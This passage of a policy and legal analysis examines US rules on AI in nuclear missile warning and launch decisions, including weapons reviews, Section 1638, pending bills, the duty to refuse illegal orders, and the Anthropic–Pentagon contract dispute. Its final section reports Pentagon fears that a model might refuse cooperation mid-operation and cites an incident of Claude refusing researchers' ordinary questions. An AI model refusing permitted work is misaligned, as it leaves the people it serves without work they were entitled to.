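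The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". According to Senator Ruben Gallego's letter to Hegseth (2026), the directive requires rigorous procedures to ensure that these weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits, allow people to stop them and resist manipulation by an adversary. A warning model would benefit from most of these checks, but the directive appears not to cover it. In his questions, Gallego also lists recommendations from decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons.

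That text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a public announcement of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest known. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that connects finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover many targeting tools, though perhaps not a model that only reports incoming missiles.

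| Rule | Status for the United States | Model that proposes targets | Warning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Not binding | Probably covered as a means | Disputed |
| Duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law | Binding, but lawyers dispute what kind of review it requires | Covered on Buchan's view | Doubtful, as the main risk concerns the UN Charter |
| Defense Department weapons review | Department policy | Probably not covered, unless integral to a weapon | Probably not covered |
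| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Department policy | Covered only as a function of a weapon system | Probably not covered |

NSPM-11 also orders a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. That policy could fill the gap by covering decision support without classifying it as a weapon.

### Zacher's claim

Jules Zacher, an American lawyer, argues that AI is entering nuclear systems "without legal review". In *The Unchecked Machine*, he blames President Trump for removing safeguards that President Biden introduced in a 2023 executive order. He wants the government to "reinstate" Article 36 reviews for every use of AI in nuclear systems, publish documentation, and make funding conditional on compliance with the law of armed conflict.

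Zacher gets some of the history wrong. Biden's order left most military and intelligence uses of AI to National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, and Trump did not replace that memorandum until June 2026. No public record shows that Biden's officials carried out Article 36 reviews of nuclear AI, so it is unclear whether there is anything to reinstate. Zacher acknowledges that the United States never ratified the Protocol, but he argues that it has accepted the principles behind Article 36 through its own policies.

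NSPM-11 better supports his complaint about lost safeguards. The privacy group EPIC criticises the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* for giving agencies little information on how to protect people's rights when they deploy AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Neither document shows whether lawyers have reviewed a particular nuclear tool.

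Zacher names no tool that entered service without a review. No review of Strategic Command's AI has been published, but states usually keep such documents secret. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09, even to weapons that the directive clearly covers. The public record would probably look much the same if lawyers had examined every tool thoroughly.

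The wording of the rules supports Zacher's concern more strongly than the lack of published reviews does, because it would let officials adopt a warning model without a weapons review. The command's lawyers may have examined its tools anyway. They can also check a planning model's work later, because the United States has stated since 2013 that its nuclear plans must comply with the law of armed conflict. They have no comparable opportunity to check a warning, because the president may have to act within minutes of receiving it.

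Publishing full reviews, as Zacher seems to want, could reveal the limits of American sensors. The government could instead disclose which kinds of tools it reviews, who conducts the reviews and whether a given system has been reviewed. Australia has published a guide to its review procedure, and France has proposed that states exchange information about theirs.

### A review of the test scenario's model

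No treaty specifically bans machine learning in missile warning. If the state in the test scenario had reviewed its model before using it, the reviewer would therefore have had to apply general rules to determine the conditions under which the state could lawfully rely on the model.

Reviewers must first establish a system's *intended use*, because they assess its normal or expected use and not every possible misuse. The developer may describe the model as a way to alert duty officers, but if the war plans include launch under attack, the expected use also includes a president retaliating because of the model's report. A reviewer who has not seen those plans could approve the model for the wrong purpose.

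A single accuracy figure is of little use for assessing *error rates*. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that a tool from Rhombus Power, a company with a US Air Force contract for strategic decision-making software, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. This 78% accuracy rate does not show how many of the errors were false alarms or how difficult the predictions were.

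A reviewer could begin with the decision and work backwards. Suppose a president should not retaliate unless the chance that the attack is real is at least 90%. If the daily probability of an attack, *p*, is 1 in 100,000, as in the invented example used earlier, and the model detects nearly every attack, then its daily false-alarm rate *f* must satisfy

*p* / *f* ≥ 9, so *f* ≤ *p* / 9 ≈ 1 in 900,000.

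That is one false alarm in about 2,500 years. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would have to run the model for about 7,400 years without a false alarm.

The requirement is much easier to meet if an independent sensor that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days has to confirm the warning. The model could then give one false alarm every 900 days, and a little over seven years without one would be enough to demonstrate this. The law does not set a 90% threshold, and the prior probability is invented, but the calculation shows why a reviewer should forbid retaliation based on the model's report alone. Since this model already combines the satellite and radar data, the reviewer would also have to require separate reports from the satellites and the radar.

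The *operating conditions* determine where those test results apply. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground, but poorly at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions. The warning model's checklist might require officers to stop relying on the model if a satellite failed, sunlight reached the sensors at an untested angle, or someone had broken into the network.

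Buchan also suggests stricter conditions for AI that developers cannot show to be explainable, predictable and secure. Reviewers might allow it only for defence, only in stable environments or only under direct human control. These restrictions would do little here because missile warning is already defensive, a nuclear crisis is unstable, and a person already gives the launch order. As a last resort, Buchan suggests refusing approval, which a reviewer could do for one use while allowing another.

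*Human procedures* need more attention than in an ordinary weapons review. Reviewers usually leave much of the judgement about a particular attack to commanders, who know the battlefield better. But in the test scenario, the engineers know the model's limits better than the president or the duty officers do. The review would have to turn those limits into instructions, such as the exact words an officer uses to tell the president that a warning is unconfirmed.

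On this basis, a reviewer could reasonably approve the model for alerting officers to possible launches, but not as the only evidence for retaliation. The officers in the test scenario would then have had to relay the report as unconfirmed.

### Changes that require a new review

An approved model will soon change. Buchan thinks a state must review a system again when it makes a material change, such as converting software that defends its own networks into software that attacks the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review. He rejects the idea that Article 36 requires continuous review, whereas Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole service life.

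Buchan's test is hard to apply to machine learning because engineers may not know whether a change is material until they have tested it. Retraining a model to ignore one kind of glare could also make it ignore some real launches. His test would give roughly these results for the warning model.

| Change | New review? |
|---|---|
| Faster hardware, with identical output | No |
| Retraining on new data | Yes, unless tests on the old cases show no material difference |
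| Lower threshold for raising an alarm | Yes |
| Data from a new satellite | Yes |
| Removal of the separate sensor reports from officers' screens | Yes, even though the model is the same |
| Use of an intelligence tool for live attack warning | Yes, because its purpose has changed |
| New missile or decoy in an adversary's arsenal | Probably, because the old tests may no longer apply |
| New treaty obligation | Yes |

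A model that kept learning while in service would gradually come to differ from the one the reviewer had approved, so it would be safer to keep the model fixed and let engineers change it only in numbered versions. NSPM-11 offers some support for this because, according to the White House, no company or other entity may modify without prior approval an AI system that American forces depend on. Separate Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, require software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. Those rules concern AI that helps to write software, but the same kind of record would help a reviewer identify what had changed in a warning model.

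Repeated reviews can also do harm by delaying the repair of a known fault. The counter-drone memorandum is meant to prevent such delays. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. For a warning model, the command could avoid much of the delay by switching the model off and using separate sensor displays again until the reviewer approves the repair.

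### What the reviewer cannot know

A legal reviewer depends on technical experts, who may not be able to explain the results either. Buchan warns that a system can have an excellent test record for reasons its developers do not understand, so its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". The reviewer would then have little basis for predicting how the system would perform in new conditions.

Secrecy also makes the legal review harder. The supplier may refuse to disclose its training data, and an intelligence agency may withhold what it knows about an adversary's plans to deceive the sensors. A government can solve these problems by giving a few reviewers wider access, but outsiders still could not judge whether those reviewers were thorough.

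Even with wider access, reviewers would lack data on real nuclear attacks and on how a president would respond to the model during one. The review should list these unknowns and restrict the model's use accordingly, because simply finding the model lawful would imply more certainty than the evidence supports.

### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review looks for ways that a launch that should never happen could happen. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in its defence legislation for 2022.

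The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, proposed in September 2026 that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It also considers a human in the loop insufficient because, as Shanahan warned, AI outside nuclear command and control can influence leaders too.

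| | Legal review | Fail-safe review |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Would the intended use be lawful? | How could accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use happen? |
| Scope | One weapon, means or method | Nuclear forces and the systems connected to them |
| Timing | Before adoption and after material changes | At regular intervals |
| Result | Approval, conditions or rejection | Weaknesses to correct |

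The difference in scope matters most for tools outside nuclear command and control. According to the New Republic, Rhombus Power also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. If software of this kind predicted an attack the day before the false alarm in the test scenario, the officers might take five missile tracks more seriously, and the president might treat the prediction as confirmation. A lawyer reviewing only the warning model could miss this, whereas a fail-safe team should examine how the two systems influence the same people. Such a tool can also prevent a mistake. Rhombus officials claim theirs helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation.

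A fail-safe review does not replace a legal review, because a deliberate, properly authorised strike on a city could pass it. Its proposals can also conflict with military aims, since extra checks against a mistaken launch may delay an intended one. But the review would give lawyers evidence they could not easily collect themselves, such as whether two supposedly independent warnings depend on the same data. It also does not require anyone to decide first whether a model counts as a weapon, so the United States could include Strategic Command's AI tools in its next fail-safe review without changing its definition of a weapon system.

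## The United States statute on AI and the president's launch decision

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, applies to AI in nuclear operations whether or not the software counts as a weapon. Congress uses this annual act to set defence policy and authorise military spending. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already set an American policy on AI in NC3, so Section 1638 was at most the first in statute, and its wording does very little to ensure human control. The advocacy group Encode, which helped to draft the section, nevertheless calls it the first such policy in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* and claims that it ensures human control.

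### The wording of Section 1638

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress declares as US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ..." on nuclear use.

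Congress uses a *statement of policy* to tell officials what it wants, but the statement usually gives nobody an enforceable right. In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a state institution relied on a federal statute that listed rights for people with developmental disabilities. The Supreme Court held that Congress had only expressed a preference. Section 1638 is even weaker because it gives no official a task and attaches no money or penalty. Pentagon lawyers can still cite it when they write requirements for a new system, and a judge might use it to interpret an ambiguous provision elsewhere.

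Under the "should not compromise" wording, an agency may use any AI as long as the nuclear safeguards keep their integrity. Congress did not specify who decides whether they have, nor did it define "nuclear safeguards." In arms control, the term usually means inspections of civilian nuclear material, which cannot be the meaning here.

The statute does not define *positive human actions* either. Turning a launch key is the obvious example. The phrase requires a person to act, but not to understand or judge anything.

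The phrase "in execution of decisions by the President" implies that the president has already decided. A model that issued its own launch order would therefore conflict with the policy. The American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would also conflict with it if software carried out a response the president had approved in advance, because no human would take part in executing the decision. A system like Perimeter, with duty officers in a bunker, might comply.

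The phrase does not cover what happens before the president decides. Congress knew AI might have a role in warning, because the same section lists "early warning networks" among the places where AI could help. Encode reads this as permitting the use of AI in early warning. The text is a little narrower, since it refers to strengthening the *security* of those networks, which could mean only defending them against hackers. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* interprets the section as requiring meaningful human control, but Congress did not use that term.

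A lawyer could argue that comparing independent sensors is itself a nuclear safeguard, and that a model compromises the safeguard's integrity if it hides a disagreement between them. This argument fits the purpose of Section 1638 better than its wording, because none of the three ways it lists concerns warning. If the state in the test scenario were the United States, it would probably have complied with Section 1638, because people carried out the president's decision.

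### Broader promises and a narrower ban

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further than Section 1638 because its promise of a human in the loop includes actions critical to "informing" the president. But a posture review binds only the administration that issues it, and a new president can replace it without asking Congress.

In October 2024 the Biden administration followed the promise with a framework that forbade national security agencies to use AI in a way that removed the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. The framework accompanied the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25.

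Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House proposed a binding rule in 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon, or selecting or engaging targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapon system that lacked meaningful human control. The bill defined such control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. It took its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09 as of the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting its directive.

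The bill's ban covered only firing a weapon and selecting its target. A warning model does neither, so the bill would not have prevented the strike in the test scenario. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes the bill more broadly, as requiring human oversight of every process that informs a launch. The sponsors quoted the posture review's promise in their findings, but the ban was much narrower. The bill expired with that Congress.

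### What remains in force and what is pending

Section 1638 has no expiry date, and there is no sign that Congress has repealed it. The 2026 defence act added little on this subject. The Institute for Law & AI highlights its provisions for a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* covers AI research at the agency that maintains American warheads, but neither this section nor the other two provisions govern a launch decision.

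The executive policies are less secure. President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, and the accompanying framework has probably lapsed with it, though its status is unclear. The human-in-the-loop promise remains in place for now. The Trump administration repeated it in May 2026, including the part about informing the president, according to the Arms Control Association. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* also describes a ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions as existing department policy.

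A binding rule could come from the defence act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Republican majority accepted this language, which came largely from a Democratic bill. The prohibition would not stop AI from being used to choose nuclear targets. Whether it would affect the use of AI in warning systems depends on how a court or agency read "decision". The natural reading is that a machine may not make the decision, but a person may still decide to launch because of a machine's output.

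On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50, 2026). On 17 November, after the midterm elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed the bill among the outgoing Congress's unfinished business. So the ban was still only a proposal that negotiators could drop or weaken.

Three Democratic bills from 2026 also mention nuclear weapons. MeriTalk reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a launch, and that Senator Adam Schiff's would put the Pentagon's existing policy into law and protect whistleblowers who report misuse of AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association.

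Senator Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closest to addressing the problem in the test scenario. It would create a category of "high-consequence" AI, which the Pentagon could not deploy until a very senior official had confirmed in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress at least 15 days before first use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Each system would need an identified human decision-maker who is trained on how it fails and has access to the information needed to understand the basis of its important outputs.

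The bill's definitions mention any use relating to NC3, but the only nuclear uses on the list of systems that the defense secretary must designate are targeting and launch. A warning model might count as AI that supports lethal targeting, or it might fall under a final category for dangerous malfunctions, which is left to the secretary's judgement. The bill also gives the decision-maker access to the basis of an output only "to the extent technically feasible". For a large learned model, little access may be feasible, although separate satellite and radar reports could be provided.

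| Text | Status | Part of the decision it covers | A model that only informs the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | In force, without penalties | Carrying out the president's decision | Not covered |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Executive policy, repeated in substance in 2026 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Covered if the action is "critical" |
| October 2024 framework | Probably lapsed | The same actions | Covered if the action is "critical" |
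| 2023 Block Nuclear Launch bill | Expired | Launch and targeting by autonomous weapons | Not covered |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Pending in November 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Probably not covered |
| Gillibrand's bill | Proposed | Approval, notice to Congress and access to information | Probably covered, but partly at the secretary's discretion |

### The president's sole authority

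The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. This authority rests on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief and on decades of practice, beginning with President Truman's 1948 decision to reserve the choice for himself. The defense secretary is normally in the chain of command between the president and the military commands, but nuclear procedures do not require the secretary's approval, and neither Congress nor the vice-president has a veto.

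A launch order goes to the Pentagon's war room or to an alternative command post. Officers there verify the president's identity and send a coded message to the crews of silos, submarines or bombers. The crews check that the message is genuine, and at least two people must act together to launch. None of these steps tests whether the order is lawful. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force decided that he did not need to know and later discharged him.

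### When an officer must refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. Under the rules for courts-martial, an order is presumed lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Obedience is no defence if the person knew the order was unlawful or if anyone of ordinary sense would have known. A court-martial rejected that defence from Lieutenant William Calley, who took part in the 1968 massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai.

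Officers accept that the duty to refuse illegal orders extends to nuclear ones. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that the military could refuse an illegal nuclear order. When senators asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. A few days later General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, said he would tell the president that such an order was illegal and expected the president to ask what would be legal instead.

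That conversation is possible when a strike is illegal because of its target, such as one meant to kill a city's inhabitants. But in the silo version of the test scenario, the president may choose an option that military lawyers approved years earlier. The only thing wrong with it is that the other country has not attacked, which nobody can tell from the order.

American case law gives an officer little support for refusing a launch order because the warning behind it might be wrong. Captain Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an army doctor, left her unit instead of deploying to the Gulf in 1991 because she considered the coming war unlawful. In her case, the highest military court held in 1995 that the duty to disobey applies only to acts so manifestly illegal that no one could rationally doubt their illegality. If a warning system reports five missiles with high confidence, an officer may suspect an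 error but can hardly call the president's order to launch manifestly illegal.

How much an officer could discover depends on rank and on the design of the system. A crew in a silo sees a valid message but none of the evidence behind it. The head of Strategic Command, who briefs the president, could compare the satellite and radar reports if they reached the command separately. If the command received only a single combined score, the commander could only trust or distrust the model, and distrusting the model is far from knowing that an order is unlawful. Software that doesn't show the underlying reports therefore weakens the duty to refuse unlawful orders in practice, even though the legal rule stays the same.

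A commander can do more before the president gives a launch order than after. Telling the president that no second sensor has confirmed the attack is ordinary military advice, which requires no finding of illegality and carries no risk of a court-martial. Refusing the order carries much greater personal risk. In November 2025, Slotkin and five other members of Congress reminded troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders, and President Trump called the video seditious.

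There is also a case against relying on refusal, because a launch crew knows far less than the president and an adversary might doubt American deterrence if every officer could reopen the decision. In 2018, political scientist Richard Betts and law professor Matthew Waxman suggested that the defense secretary certify that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is lawful. They limited this to the first use of nuclear weapons because there might be no time for it during an attack. A 2017 bill by Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have required a declaration of war before first use, unless the president determined that the enemy had already launched a nuclear strike. Both proposals have the same weakness in the test scenario, because a false warning makes a first strike look like retaliation and so removes the extra check when it is most needed.

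### Who could sue

Anyone asking a federal court to enforce Section 1638 would first need standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. A fear of accidental nuclear war that everybody shares is too general to qualify. Individual members of Congress have also rarely established standing since the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by six of them in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997).

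A serving officer may also be unable to get a ruling. In 2016 Captain Nathan Smith, an army intelligence officer, asked a court to rule on whether the campaign against Islamic State was legal, because he had sworn to uphold the Constitution. The judge found that he had suffered no injury and that the dispute was a *political question*, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. An appeals court later set the ruling aside because Smith had left the army and no longer had a stake in the outcome.

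The general statute on challenges to government agencies would not help much. The president is not an agency under that statute, and a court can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific step, which Section 1638 does not do.

Victims of a mistaken strike would have an obvious injury, but American courts have turned away similar claims. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners said the intelligence was wrong. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *El-Shifa v. United States* that judges could not decide whether the president had been right to attack. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), another appeals court was willing to hear a case brought by families of passengers on Flight 655, but it dismissed their claim against the government because the government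 keeps its immunity for the wartime combat activities of its forces.

Secrecy would probably defeat any case that survived. The government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, under a privilege the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash had asked for the Air Force's accident report, and the Air Force refused, saying the aircraft had been testing secret equipment. The report, which became public about fifty years later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. The government would have a stronger reason to withhold a warning model's test data than it had in *Reynolds*, and a judge would have no easy way to tell whether disclosure would endanger national security or only embarrass the government.

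### What Congress can do

Congress can enforce its wishes more effectively than a court can, provided it acts before anyone installs the system. A funding ban like Markey's applies to contracts and budgets. An official who knowingly violates it may commit an offence, and although prosecutions are practically unknown, contracting officers and auditors take such limits seriously. Congress banned research towards new low-yield nuclear weapons in 1993, and the ban lasted through a change of president until Congress repealed it ten years later.

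Reporting requirements are easier to pass than a ban, and Congress can attach penalties to them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds that the Senate bill has many reporting requirements and would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The Senate committee also wants a repository of AI failures and near misses, and the House committee has approved a similar programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. If either covered NC3, it would record a model's false alarms even when officers caught them. The defence committees can read such reports in classified form, so secrecy is much less of a problem for them than for plaintiffs.

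The quality of reports depends on the testing behind them. The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check autonomous and AI systems, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress would have to reject the cut for its rule to work.

### The dispute over a binding ban

Supporters of a ban mainly want a rule that outlasts an administration. In a press release carried by Framingham Source, a local news site, Markey said his bill would guard against "any future change in policy". NSM-25, for example, lasted less than two years. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that the department's policy on autonomous weapons should change more often than in the past, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He was not discussing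 nuclear launch, but a policy that changes often offers little long-term assurance. Guerra adds that a statute could build confidence with China without American concessions over Taiwan.

Opponents can reply that the policy already exists and no American official has proposed letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, so a ban would prevent nothing at present. It would also limit a future president who might need an automated response if new weapons threatened to destroy the country's leadership. They can also argue that Congress might lack the constitutional power to tell the president how to conduct a nuclear war. This objection is weaker against a limit on what the Pentagon may buy, since the Constitution gives Congress control of military spending.

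The flexibility argument has some force, but it is an argument for keeping a dead hand possible, and its supporters should have to defend that openly. A future Congress that found the argument persuasive could repeal the ban. Until then, the United States loses very little by keeping the ban, because it forbids only what nobody intends to do.

Vague definitions are a more serious problem. Gillibrand's bill uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations for human-defined objectives. That could cover warning software that the United States has used for decades. A ban on all AI that informs the president might therefore disable the existing system or, more likely, lead officials to interpret the ban so narrowly that it had no effect. A ban limited to the final decision avoids this problem but does not cover AI that informs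 the president, which is how AI is most likely to contribute to a mistaken launch.

Chaudhry and Klein (2023) recognise this gap in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a brief for the Future of Life Institute. They argue that a human at the end of the process is unlikely to prevent escalation, and they want meaningful human control at every step. Guerra likewise regards legislation as essential but insufficient.

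Congress could avoid much of the problem of defining AI by regulating the information the president receives. A statute could require whoever briefs the president to report what each independent type of sensor has detected, whether it could have detected the attack, and whether software combined the results. This requirement would apply equally to a neural network and to a faulty circuit from 1980. The president would remain free to launch, which would largely answer the objection about flexibility. The defence committees could check compliance in exercises.

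## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the liability of AI suppliers

In early 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, from defence work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model. Neither limit concerned nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that Claude is part of a warning or launch system. But the case shows how little control a supplier has once the military holds its software. This matters when deciding how much responsibility the supplier should bear for the software's errors.

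### The two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account of the facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in place when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

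That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

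In its coverage of the talks in February, the Washington Post cited an unnamed defence official as saying that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this false and said it had agreed to missile defence uses. Michael later stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Even in the official's account, the question was about intercepting a missile, not a retaliatory launch.

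### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier's terms could block a lawful use nobody had foreseen. It also worried that a supplier's training shapes what a model will refuse to do, and that the buyer cannot find those refusals by reading the software. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon cited an incident in which Claude had refused researchers' questions at another agency. That agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem, but the Pentagon's general concern does not depend on this incident.

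Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

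Neither side's preferred terms would have prevented the strike in the test scenario. A president gives the order, so the launch is not autonomous, and using software to inform a president is lawful.

### Two statutes and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March, under two statutes that define the term differently. Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a separate court.

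| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all term for what that person might do to a system or product | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
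| Ruling on free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The government first argued that Anthropic could alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned this claim, but the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply new versions. Huamani's Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

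Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" that precede it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

The judges also disagreed about motive. The majority reasoned, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down. The California court relied on a memo in which Michael said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also noted that Michael was still negotiating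 the day after the designation and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The memo gives some support to both courts, because Michael complains in it about the contract terms as well as the publicity.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since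 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under Section 3252, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

### What a contract can and cannot do

A contract can restrict how a model is used, but the supplier may never learn of a breach. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Even a supplier that discovered a breach could usually recover only money, because American courts rarely order the government to perform a contract, and the government can normally end one whenever it likes.

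Testing clauses are more useful because they take effect before anyone relies on the system. A contract for a warning model could require specified tests and bar a new version from service until it passes them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new version of Claude before approving it, and Anthropic neither conducted nor supervised those tests. A contract can also require each party to keep records that an investigator would need and that might otherwise not be saved.

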